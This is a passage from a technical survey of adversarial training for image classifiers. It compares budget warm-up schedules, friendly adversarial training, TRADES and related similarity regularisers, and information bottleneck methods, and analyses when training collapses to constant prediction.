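$$\varepsilon(d) = \min\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\Big)$$

With $\varepsilon_{\max}$ set to twice the target, the budget rises from zero to the target over the first half of the period and then stays constant. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with a target of 8/255, the budget is 4/255 at epoch 50 and reaches the target at epoch 100. A cosine schedule starts more slowly and gave similar results.

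As the earlier one-weight example showed, moving away from zero weights lowers the loss more when the budget is smaller. Under this schedule, the attack weakens the signal only after the network has started to learn.

Liu and colleagues compared the linear schedule with a constant budget. The table gives error rates as percentages, with the standard deviation across runs. The robust errors come from 50-step PGD on MNIST and ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. VGG is a convolutional network without skip connections.

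| Data, network and budget | Clean error, constant | Clean error, linear | Robust error, constant | Robust error, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | 1.56 ± 0.17 | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 8.58 ± 0.89 | 6.69 ± 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 8/255 | 18.62 ± 0.06 | 18.55 ± 0.14 | 55.00 ± 0.08 | 53.46 ± 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 28.25 ± 0.47 | 23.56 ± 0.95 | 56.22 ± 0.43 | 56.09 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of three ResNet18s | 21.00 ± 0.05 | 20.26 ± 0.28 | 48.98 ± 0.25 | 48.60 ± 0.13 |
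| CIFAR-10, ensemble of three VGGs | 28.33 ± 0.81 | 21.88 ± 0.33 | 54.24 ± 0.28 | 53.03 ± 0.14 |

For a single ResNet18, warm-up lowered robust error by about 1.5 points, much more than the spread between runs. For a single VGG, the difference in robust error was smaller than the spread, but clean error fell by almost five points.

PGD overestimates the robustness of the MNIST networks. Under Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, the robust error was 19.58 ± 0.45 with a constant budget and 17.05 ± 0.47 with the linear schedule. The benefit of warm-up is clearer than under PGD because the spreads are smaller.

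Liu and colleagues built the ensembles using what they call periodic adversarial scheduling. They reset the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150, saved the network at the end of each period and combined the three networks' predictions. This gives much lower robust error, but most of the gain for ResNet18 comes from resetting the learning rate and combining three networks, which lowered its robust error from 55.00% to 48.98% at a constant budget. Adding the linear budget schedule lowered it by another 0.4 points.

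Warm-up improved the networks in this table, but none of them had collapsed at a constant budget. The clear cases of warm-up preventing collapse are on MNIST, where it made Liu and colleagues' narrow LeNets trainable at 0.4. Shaeiri and colleagues had similar success with an almost identical schedule, which raised the budget by 0.01 per epoch. Their network reached 91% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, about the same as with the two-stage method.

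On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Their two-stage method worked better, perhaps because it trained for 150 epochs at a manageable budget before increasing it. Liu and colleagues' success on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, because networks could already be trained at a budget of 8/255 without warm-up.

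Warming up the learning rate did not bring similar benefits. Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST at a constant budget of 0.4, raising the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs. With a final rate of 0.0001, robust accuracy was lower than with budget warm-up. With 0.0003 or 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge. The comparison was uneven, since budget warm-up lasted about 50 epochs rather than ten. Still, a smaller budget changes which direction lowers the loss, while a smaller learning rate only shortens the steps.

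### Starting at half the budget

A simpler schedule uses half the budget for the first epochs and the full budget afterwards, as in the vulnerability-aware method mentioned earlier. In the linear model from the section on weight updates, a feature's weight can grow steadily only if μ, the feature's average agreement with the label, exceeds the budget, so halving the budget lowers this threshold during the first epochs.

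With a learning rate of 0.1 and a full budget of 8/255 (0.0314), the weight of a feature with μ = 0.05 grows by about 0.0009 per update at the full budget and 0.0017 at half of it, while the weights are small. Features strong enough to survive the full attack can therefore grow almost twice as fast in the first phase.

In this model, the network also learns features in the first phase that it later has to unlearn. At half the budget, a positive weight on a feature with μ = 0.02 grows by about 0.0002 per update. After the switch to the full budget, it shrinks by about 0.0006 per update. By then, the stronger features have moved the network away from constant prediction.

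Shaeiri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run from 8/255 to 16/255 followed the same pattern, with a very long first phase. Their run to 32/255 began at a quarter of its final budget and ended with a much weaker network. These two runs do not show whether starting at half the final budget is better than starting at a quarter, because their final budgets also differed.

### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the full budget but often uses only part of it. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, K, even after the network has misclassified the image. The friendly version works as follows:

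1. Start from the clean image and check whether the network classifies it correctly.
2. While the classification is correct, take another PGD step, up to K steps in total.
3. Once the network misclassifies the image, take at most τ further steps and stop.

With τ = 0, the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, and with τ = K it is ordinary PGD. The idea is to train on a perturbation that the network misclassifies by a small margin, instead of the one with the highest loss.

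Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD can push images of one class into another class's region, so the network has to give different labels to examples it can hardly tell apart. In an eight-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, they found that 20-step PGD thoroughly mixed the two classes' features in the seventh layer, while the version with τ = 0 kept them mostly separate.

The rule also provides a gentle start without a schedule. An untrained network classifies only about 10% of images correctly when there are ten classes. With τ = 0, the other 90% receive no perturbation, so the first updates are close to ordinary training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with different budgets, each step was a tenth of the budget, so with τ = 3 an image that the network already misclassified could move by at most 30% of the budget. As the network improves, the attack needs more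 steps to fool it, and the examples become harder. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the average number of gradient computations per image rose during training.

They trained ResNet-18 networks for 80 epochs at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.06 on SVHN. They report that plain training "basically fails" above 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.03 on SVHN, while friendly training kept higher clean and robust accuracy at larger budgets. With τ = 3, however, friendly training's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped at budgets above 0.09. Above about 0.075, both methods did poorly under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss from the one used in training.

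Choosing τ involves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Stopping immediately (τ = 0) gave the best clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy levelled off at around τ = 2, and larger values only reduced clean accuracy. Gui and colleagues' single-step experiments fit this pattern. Attacking only correctly classified images, which is nearly what τ = 0 does, also lowered robust accuracy in those experiments.

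At ordinary budgets, friendly training mainly improves clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network reached 89.34 ± 0.22% on clean images and 46.13 ± 0.41% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. With a training budget of 16/255, friendly training reached 87.00 ± 0.20% and 49.86 ± 0.33%. A larger training budget can therefore improve robustness to ordinary attacks, provided training does not fail.

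These experiments do not show how often friendly training prevents constant prediction. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that plain training fails is its lower accuracy, which could also come from a network that learned poorly but still gave different predictions for different inputs.

### Vision transformers and larger datasets

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They lack the built-in preference for local patterns that convolutional networks have. Ordinary training makes up for this with strong data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. Common methods include MixUp and CutMix, which combine two images, and Random Erasing, which removes part of one.

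*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that this standard recipe works poorly in adversarial training and gives the false impression that transformers are unsuited to it. The study varied budget warm-up, data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Augmentation mattered most, and strong augmentation gave worse results.

One possible reason is that augmentation and the attack both make training examples harder, so their effects add up. If so, introducing strong augmentation gradually might help for the same reason that raising the budget gradually does. But poor final performance is weaker evidence of a difficult start than a loss that never falls. The result supports using less augmentation, but only a separate comparison could show whether increasing it gradually is better.

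The early failure on ImageNet described in the previous section came from single-step training, so it gives little guidance here.

### When the loss favours the easiest examples

Training can be made too easy. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a method for improving probabilistic robustness, the chance that the network still classifies an image correctly after a random perturbation. The method generates perturbed images with noisy gradient steps and then gives less weight to those with a high loss, so it could end up ignoring hard examples altogether.

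In theory, the method draws many perturbations of the same image. In practice, it draws one perturbation for each image in a batch, so the weights have to be comparable between images. The correct weight for image i has two factors:

$$w_i \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[e^{\,c L(u,\,y_i)}\big]\; e^{-c L(x_i^{\text{adv}},\,y_i)}$$

Here c > 0 sets the strength of the attack, u is a randomly perturbed copy of the image, and $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial example. The second factor is small when the adversarial example has a high loss, but the first factor compensates for this because it is large when the image is vulnerable in general. However, the first factor takes too much computation to evaluate for every image.

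Leaving it out distorts the weights. With cross-entropy, $e^{-cL}$ equals the true-class confidence raised to the power c. If c = 10, for example, an image with a confidence of 0.9 gets about 3.5 billion times the weight of one with a confidence of 0.1. Nearly all the weight goes to the easiest examples, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call "catastrophic weight collapse".

Under the same formula, this could lead to constant prediction. If an untrained network slightly favours one class, it gives images of that class a higher true-class confidence, and with c = 10 an image at 0.2 gets 1,024 times the weight of one at 0.1. The next updates would then mostly teach the network to predict the class it already favours. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir argue for the weight collapse from the formula, without a training run that demonstrates it, so the link to constant prediction is a hypothesis.

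They solve this by replacing c in the weights with a much smaller number, such as 0.001. The image with a confidence of 0.9 then gets only 1.002 times the weight of the one at 0.1. This removes the danger but makes the weighting almost uniform. Even a difference of 10 in the loss changes the weight by only about 1%.

Surprisingly, then, the weighting seems to have large effects in Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's experiments. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 classes, it raised probabilistic robustness at the largest perturbation scale from 63.98% to 67.12%. For a ResNet-18 on the same data, the figure changed from 59.83% to 59.78%. They report these results without a spread across runs. If they used 0.001 throughout, chance differences between runs could plausibly explain the wide ResNet's gain.

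The method also gives less worst-case robustness than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with it scored 32.53% under PGD, compared with 45.80% after PGD training. Its probabilistic robustness at the largest scale was higher, at 80.62% compared with 77.03%. Without the weighting, the method scored 32.15% and 79.81% on these two measures, so most of the change came from the way it generates examples.

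### How much depends on learning rate, width and seed

The budget at which training fails depends on more than the dataset. Shaeiri and colleagues could not train from random weights on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, but Liu and colleagues could with a full-width LeNet, which reached 91.4% accuracy under PGD (a robust error of 8.58%). This is about the same as Shaeiri and colleagues' result after a warm start.

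The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference. Shaeiri and colleagues had no success with the Adam optimiser at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Plain gradient descent, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, another initialisation and different PGD settings didn't help either. Liu and colleagues used Adam at 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate in the other study, and found that this rate worked best at a constant budget. Their attack also took smaller steps, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. With budget warm-up, a wider range of learning rates worked.

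The CIFAR-10 threshold is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues trained with PGD at 32/255, apparently without a warm start, and reached 34.70% clean and 16.1% robust accuracy. Shaeiri and colleagues got almost the same results with a warm start (33% and 16%), although the networks and test attacks differed. A warm start may therefore compensate for training settings poorly suited to a large perturbation budget, but produce a network no better than well-chosen settings would.

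Width has a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues' two narrowest LeNets failed to train at the learning rate that worked for the wider ones, possibly because of dead layers. But more capacity does not guarantee success. Shaeiri and colleagues also failed to train a ResNet-18 on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.4 with any optimiser they tried.

The random seed matters most near the point of failure. Repeated runs of a successful configuration usually differ by less than one percentage point in robust error, as the table of warm-up results shows. But when Liu and colleagues tested learning-rate warm-up with five runs per setting, the two higher rates gave both successes and failures. One run near that point may therefore not be enough to tell whether plain training works.

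The same problem can make a remedy look effective. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also applied their weighting to FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD was 0.00% without the weighting and 42.63% with it, while a ResNet-18's was close to zero with or without it. If the weights again differed by only about 1%, the weighted wide ResNet may have avoided catastrophic overfitting by chance in one run. A comparison needs several seeds, with the number of failed runs reported separately, because an average over collapsed and successful runs is not typical of either group.

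## Regularisers that keep responses to clean and perturbed inputs similar

Some methods attack at full strength from the start, whereas budget warm-up keeps the attack weak until the network has learned something. These methods compute the classification loss on the clean image and use the perturbed copy only in a similarity regulariser, a loss term that penalises differences between the network's responses to the two images. The best-known example is TRADES (2019).

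### The TRADES loss and its relatives

Let p(x) be the class probabilities that the network gives for a clean image x, and p(x′) those for a perturbed copy x′. For an image with correct label y, the TRADES loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two classes and the attack lowers the model's confidence in the true class from 0.8 to 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.223 and the divergence is 0.193, so with β = 6, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the loss is 1.38.

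TRADES also changes the attack, using PGD to raise the divergence instead of the cross-entropy used in plain adversarial training. Unlike the cross-entropy, the divergence doesn't depend on the correct label. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and PGD starting from that point wouldn't change the image. The attack therefore starts from a copy with a tiny amount of random noise.

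*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) compares the losses of several related methods. In the table, CE is cross-entropy and G is the features in the layer before the output. The table adds feature matching for comparison.

| Method | Classification loss | Similarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | CE on x′ | None |
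| TRADES | CE on x | β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) |
| MART | Boosted CE on x′ | λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)) |
| Feature matching | CE on x′ | λ · ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖₂ |

MART's boosted cross-entropy adds a penalty on the probability of the most likely wrong class. MART also weights the similarity term by 1 − p_y(x), so the term counts more for images whose correct class gets a low probability from the network even without an attack.

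Adversarial logit pairing (2018) compares the raw output scores for clean and perturbed inputs instead of the probabilities. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Liu and JaJa, 2018) compares features one layer earlier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its penalty raised a small ResNet's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.72% to 44.25%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.79% to 79.52%. On MNIST at 0.3, both accuracies rose. The networks trained without the penalty had not collapsed, so these gains don't show that feature matching prevents collapse.

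### What a similarity term does at constant prediction

If a network gives every input the same output, p(x) and p(x′) are equal and the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, so its gradient with respect to the weights is also zero. A TRADES update at that point therefore follows only the clean loss, as in ordinary training, whatever the perturbation budget.

In the earlier one-weight model with a budget of 1.2, moving θ away from 0 does not lower the plain adversarial training loss.

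| θ | Plain adversarial loss | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −0.2 | 0.713 | 0.605 | 0.641 |
| −0.5 | 0.744 | 0.518 | 0.737 |
| −1 | 0.798 | 0.475 | 1.286 |

When θ is slightly negative, the clean loss is about |θ|/2 lower than at θ = 0, while the divergence is only about ε²θ²/8. A small enough negative θ therefore lowers the TRADES loss for any β. But the best θ is only about −2/(1 + βε²). With β = 6, it is −0.21, and the model's confidence on the clean input is 55%. With β = 100, the confidence is 50.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from constant prediction in a training log.

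The model also doesn't become robust when it stops predicting a constant. At θ = −0.2 it classifies the clean input correctly but misclassifies the attacked one. No weight could do better on the attacked input, because the attack can reverse any feature this model has.

A constant output minimises the similarity term, so the term provides no gradient to move a collapsed network. If the term's weight is too large, it can keep a network close to collapse. These points follow from the formulas, and the example is an illustration, not a published result. Recovery with TRADES also depends on the clean loss still having a gradient, so TRADES can't recover a network with a dead layer.

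The other methods in the table cannot escape this way, because they compute their classification loss on the perturbed image. With two classes, MART's boosted cross-entropy is exactly twice the plain adversarial loss, so in the one-weight model it also stops helping at ε = 1. Feature matching stops helping at a smaller ε. Liu and JaJa's distance is not squared, so it grows in proportion to |θ| and has a kink at zero. If the model's score θx serves as its feature, training leaves zero only when ε is below 1/(1 + 2λ), or one third for λ = 1. A deep network could avoid some of this penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging its output weights.

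When Lin and colleagues used only AAER's limit on output changes, the network's accuracy was near chance. This is some evidence that such penalties can push a network towards making the same prediction for every input.

Results on SVHN are more reassuring. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on it at 8/255, with seven runs per method. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.96% for plain adversarial training, 49.51% for TRADES and 44.98% for MART. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.2 points, too narrow for any run to have collapsed. The MART failure on SVHN described in the next section therefore does not occur in every setup. Li and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.01 on SVHN, a tenth of their CIFAR-10 rate, which may have helped all three methods.

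### A test with random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the strongest evidence that TRADES can train where plain adversarial training fails. They replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random classes, so a network could reduce its training loss only by memorising individual images. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and set β to 6 for TRADES.

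With the true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on clean and attacked training images. With random labels, plain training failed to converge, but TRADES reached 99.80% on clean training images and 99.55% on attacked ones, so the network had enough capacity to fit the random labels. As expected, the TRADES network did not generalise, scoring 9.79% on clean test images and 0.15% on attacked ones.

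Dong and colleagues tried hard to make plain training work:

- It converged at a budget of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.
- Two larger networks, WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16, failed too.
- Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or its schedule did not help, and neither did replacing PGD with FGSM.

The contrast between the two methods also appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other types of network, and under an L2 budget. However, TRADES did not reach 100% robust training accuracy on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, TRADES still converged at a perturbation size of 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100%, even with the true labels.

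Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean loss in TRADES. During the first 25 epochs on random labels, accuracy on clean training images began to rise while accuracy on attacked ones did not. The KL term's gradient was much smaller than the clean loss's at first and became larger later. This is consistent with the clean loss moving the network away from constant prediction before the similarity term takes effect.

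Dong and colleagues also argue that the gradients of plain adversarial training are unstable. Starting from a newly initialised network, they moved the weights a short way in a random direction and computed new attacks. The gradient changed abruptly for plain training and much more smoothly for TRADES. Liu and colleagues had found that attacks on trained networks barely changed when the weights moved in random directions, so this instability may be specific to the start of training, when the output hardly depends on the image. Dong and colleagues' theorem about the instability closely resembles Liu and colleagues' Proposition 2, and neither proves that these jumps in the gradient occur.

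Their most useful experiment changed the loss instead of measuring it. They trained on

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(x, y) + \gamma \max_{x'} L(x', y)$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so that training began with clean images and ended as plain adversarial training. This converged on random labels. The mixture contains no similarity term, so a clean loss at the start is enough to fix the problem, and the KL divergence is not essential. Like budget warm-up, the schedule gives the network an easier task first.

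Random labels are an extreme case because images with the same label have nothing in common. For the linear classifier discussed earlier, zero weights are optimal once the budget reaches half the largest per-pixel difference between the classes' average images. With random labels, those averages differ only by chance. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class and a pixel standard deviation of about 0.25, so each average has a sampling error of about 0.25/√5000, or 0.9/255. The threshold should therefore be around 2/255. This is close to where Dong and colleagues' plain training failed, but their deep network can use far more than average pixel values, so the match could be a coincidence.

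Images that truly belong to the same class share features, so plain adversarial training can usually get started at 8/255. However, it again failed at 8/255 when 80% of the labels were replaced at random. Dong and colleagues compared 100 correctly labelled images with 100 wrongly labelled ones. Under plain adversarial training, the two groups produced gradients of almost the same size. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which helped the network learn to classify.

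With all labels correct but a budget of 64/255, plain training also failed to converge, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy. Dong and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for clean and attacked images at this budget. As in the one-weight model, much of what TRADES learned may have been useful only without an attack. The models in the failed runs probably gave the same prediction for every image, but the paper does not confirm this by counting predicted classes.

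Whether a network memorises random labels also depends on the rest of the training recipe. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with TRADES, data augmentation and weight decay lowered robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 69.62%, while clean training accuracy stayed above 99%. This suggests that standard regularisers do limit memorisation of attacked images, although Dong and colleagues write that they make no significant difference to TRADES's ability to memorise random labels.

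### Whether splitting the loss makes it easier

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, explain the advantage of TRADES differently. They view it as plain adversarial training with the loss split into two parts, one from the label to the clean output and one from the clean output to the perturbed output. For two classes and β = 1, they prove that the parts sum to at most the original loss, provided the perturbed image is harder to classify than the clean one.

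The difference has a simple form. If p is the true-class confidence on the clean image, and m and m′ are the margins (the true class's score minus the other class's) on the clean and perturbed images, then

$$L_{\text{plain}} - L_{\text{TRADES}} = (1-p)(m - m')$$

In the earlier example, where confidence fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the plain loss is 0.693 and the TRADES loss with β = 1 is 0.416. The difference is 0.2 × 1.386, or 0.277. If the perturbation raises confidence instead, m′ is larger than m and the TRADES loss is higher than the plain loss.

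This result does not explain how training escapes constant prediction. When predictions are constant, m and m′ are equal, so the two losses have the same value and differ only in their gradients. A lower loss also isn't necessarily easier to minimise. Halving a loss function lowers its value everywhere but doesn't change which network weights minimise it. The inequality also doesn't always hold at the values of β used in practice. With β = 6, the TRADES loss in the example is 1.38, about twice the plain loss.

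Wu and colleagues used the idea to split the loss further. Their method, FAIT, takes an image from partway through the PGD attack and adds together two divergences, one from the clean output to the output for this intermediate image, and one from that intermediate output to the final output. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than one trained with TRADES, and worked with a larger weight on the similarity term.

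They also proposed rewarding outputs with high entropy, meaning probabilities spread across the classes. This also improved robustness on CIFAR-10. The reward could be risky at the start of training, because a network that gives every class equal probability, whatever the input, has the highest possible entropy. Their theory doesn't cover this case because it compares only networks that make the same predictions.

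### Perturbations that raise true-class confidence

Virtual adversarial training, an earlier relative of TRADES, was designed for datasets with few labels, so its attack does not use the label and can move an image towards its correct class. The method uses cross-entropy on the labelled images and a KL term on the unlabelled ones. It treats the clean output as a fixed target, so updates change only the perturbed output.

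In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) proved that, for logistic regression with two classes, a small perturbation chosen to maximise the divergence, as in this attack, always moves the input towards the decision boundary. The divergence is almost symmetrical around the clean input, so moving towards the boundary increases it only slightly more than moving away. If the model's score is 0.2, for example, lowering it by 0.24, towards the boundary, gives a divergence of 0.00717, while raising it by the same amount gives 0.00705.

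Because of this near-symmetry, the usual fast approximation finds the line along which the output changes most, but not which direction to follow along it. The wrong direction moves the image away from the boundary, so Kim and colleagues try both and keep the one with the larger divergence. They make this correction in the attack, before the similarity term affects the weight update.

Moving an image towards the decision boundary lowers the model's confidence in the true class if the model classifies the image correctly, but raises it if the model misclassifies the image. An attack in TRADES can therefore raise true-class confidence even when it works as intended.

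Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call a nearby input with unusually low loss a collaborative example. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, the share of perturbed images that were collaborative stayed below 50% and fell steadily. The two-class model suggests that the share fell because the network misclassified fewer images as training went on. It also implies that higher confidence on TRADES's own perturbed images is not evidence of an inverted order. Testing for an inverted order would require an attack that uses the correct label.

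Collaborative examples are easy to find by running PGD in reverse, so that each step lowers the loss. Li and colleagues could bring the loss almost to zero this way in ordinarily trained networks. It was harder in adversarially trained networks, because the loss varied less around each image. Training an otherwise ordinary network, without adversarial examples, to give similar outputs on clean and collaborative images raised its robust accuracy considerably from about 0%, but TRADES was still clearly better.

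Squeeze training, Li and colleagues' main proposal, uses both extremes. For each image it looks for a collaborative example x⁺ and an adversarial example x⁻, and minimises

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \beta \max_{x^+,\,x^-} D\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big), \qquad p_y(x^+) \ge p_y(x) \ge p_y(x^-)$$

Here D is a symmetric measure of difference. An average of the KL divergences in the two directions worked best. At each attack step, the program compares the clean image and the two current candidates, restarts from the two with the highest and lowest loss, and moves them to increase D. This enforces the order in the constraint.

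On the invented curve from the section on single-step training, TRADES with a thorough attack compares the clean image with the dip, giving a divergence of 0.18. Squeeze training compares the dip with the far end, where confidence is highest, giving 0.50, so its penalty covers both the region where confidence is too low and the region where it is too high. The penalty still doesn't require confidence to fall steadily as the perturbation grows, because it depends only on which example has the higher confidence, not on which is further from the clean image.

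On CIFAR-10, squeeze training reached 83.10% clean accuracy and 50.50% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.41% and 49.37% for TRADES. On SVHN, its robust accuracy was 50.54%, compared with 49.51% for TRADES. These differences are several times the width of the confidence intervals, but all the networks had trained normally. When a network gives the same output for every input, D is zero and only the clean loss drives the update, so squeeze training should escape constant prediction in the same way as TRADES. Nobody appears to have tested whether it prevents an inverted order in training that would otherwise produce one.

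Li and colleagues also report that the attack and the weight update need to use the same measure of difference. When the measures differed, the network did better under 20-step PGD but worse under stronger attacks, which is a sign of misleading gradients. Single-step TRADES and logit pairing failed, which showed that a similarity term does not compensate for a weak attack.

### The cost in accuracy, and conflicting gradients

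The effect of TRADES on clean accuracy varies between studies and datasets. In Li and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower than that of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point higher on SVHN. Waseda and colleagues found larger losses, of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

The weight β controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 stopped improving once β exceeded 9, while clean accuracy kept falling. By the analysis above, a very large β would eventually make the network predict nearly the same output for every input, though their experiments did not go that far.

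Waseda and colleagues examined the gradients to explain the lost accuracy. They trained a network with cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images, plus a penalty on the cosine distance between the features of each clean image and its perturbed version. For over 40% of the network's parameters, the gradients of the classification loss and the similarity penalty had opposite signs. They found the same conflict in TRADES.

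A similarity penalty can bring clean and perturbed features together by moving either set. Moving the perturbed features towards the clean ones removes the effect of the attack, but moving the clean features towards the perturbed ones damages features that were useful for classification. When Waseda and colleagues trained with only the part of the penalty that moves the clean features, it conflicted severely with the classification objective. Their method, AR-AT, prevents this with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean features as constants when computing the update. Virtual adversarial training also treats the clean output as a constant.

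The stop-gradient alone did not reliably help. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two losses, so a negative value means the gradients conflict overall.

| Change to the basic method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
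| Separate batch normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

Clean and perturbed images produce different values inside the network, so batch normalisation with one shared average may suit neither. AR-AT keeps separate statistics for the two during training and uses the statistics from perturbed images afterwards. The stop-gradient makes clean and perturbed features less alike, which makes sharing statistics more harmful. This is probably why the stop-gradient helps most when the statistics are separate.

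A model can also make useful predictions when its features for clean and perturbed inputs are very similar. With the basic method, the cosine similarity between these features was 0.9985, and the model still classified 82.93% of clean images correctly. Its features for different classes were less clearly separated than AR-AT's, so the method may have gained some of this similarity by making classes harder to tell apart.

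AR-AT also balances the losses on clean and perturbed images automatically, which could protect against constant prediction, although Waseda and colleagues introduced this to avoid tuning. The loss on perturbed images is weighted by the previous epoch's clean training accuracy, and the loss on clean images gets the rest of the weight. In a network stuck at 10% accuracy, 90% of the classification weight would go to clean images. The weight would shift to perturbed images only as the network learned, much like Dong and colleagues' schedule for γ. AR-AT trained well with fixed weights too, so these experiments don't show whether the automatic balance ever prevents a collapse.

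The complete method reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. Nearly all of the gain was in clean accuracy. On a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.33% to 90.89%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was about one percentage point lower than with TRADES. The best strength for the similarity penalty was 30 for the ResNet-18 and 100 for the WideResNet.

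Comparisons with plain adversarial training need more care, because robust overfitting could account for much of the apparent advantage of similarity terms. Waseda and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 scored 42.42% under AutoAttack, close to the 41.84% that Dong and colleagues' plain network scored at the end of training. Dong and colleagues' network had scored 47.74% at its best checkpoint.

Dong and colleagues reduced that overfitting by adding a term that penalises the distance between the network's output on a perturbed image and a running average of its past outputs on the clean version. The drop in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and final checkpoints shrank from 5.90 points to 0.97. They increased the term's weight gradually, so it has little effect in the first epochs, when a network is most likely to get stuck making the same prediction for every input.

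## Regularisers based on information measures

Whereas similarity regularisers compare a network's responses to two versions of the same image, information regularisers control how much the network's features reveal about the input, the label or both. Most are meant to keep only the information needed to identify the class, which should leave less for an attack to exploit. But a network that gives every image the same output reveals nothing about its input, so limiting information could cause constant prediction as well as prevent it.

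### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and the features Z that a layer computes from it,

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\right]$$

The mutual information I(Y;Z) is zero when Y and Z are independent and positive otherwise. If Y is a label with ten equally common classes, the lowest cross-entropy a classifier can reach from the features Z alone is ln 10 − I(Y;Z). If Z carries no information about the label, the loss therefore cannot fall below ln 10 ≈ 2.303, the loss from always assigning equal probability to every class.

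The information bottleneck, an idea from 1999, looks for features that predict the label while keeping as little as possible about the input:

$$\min_Z\; -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

A constant Z makes both terms zero. Since Z depends only on the image, it can't hold more information about the label than about the image. In this exact form of the bottleneck, the objective therefore can't fall below zero when β ≥ 1, so collapse to a constant Z is optimal. When β < 1 and the image determines the label, setting Z equal to the label gives −(1 − β) ln 10, which is lower than the zero from a constant Z.

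Mutual information is hard to use as a loss for an ordinary network. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that it is infinite when continuous features are an exact function of a continuous input. Estimators avoid this by adding noise to the features or sorting them into bins, but the estimate then depends on the noise level or bin width and mostly reflects how tightly the features cluster. In one of their examples, five points spread over five bins give 2.32 bits, while five points in two bins give 0.97 bits.

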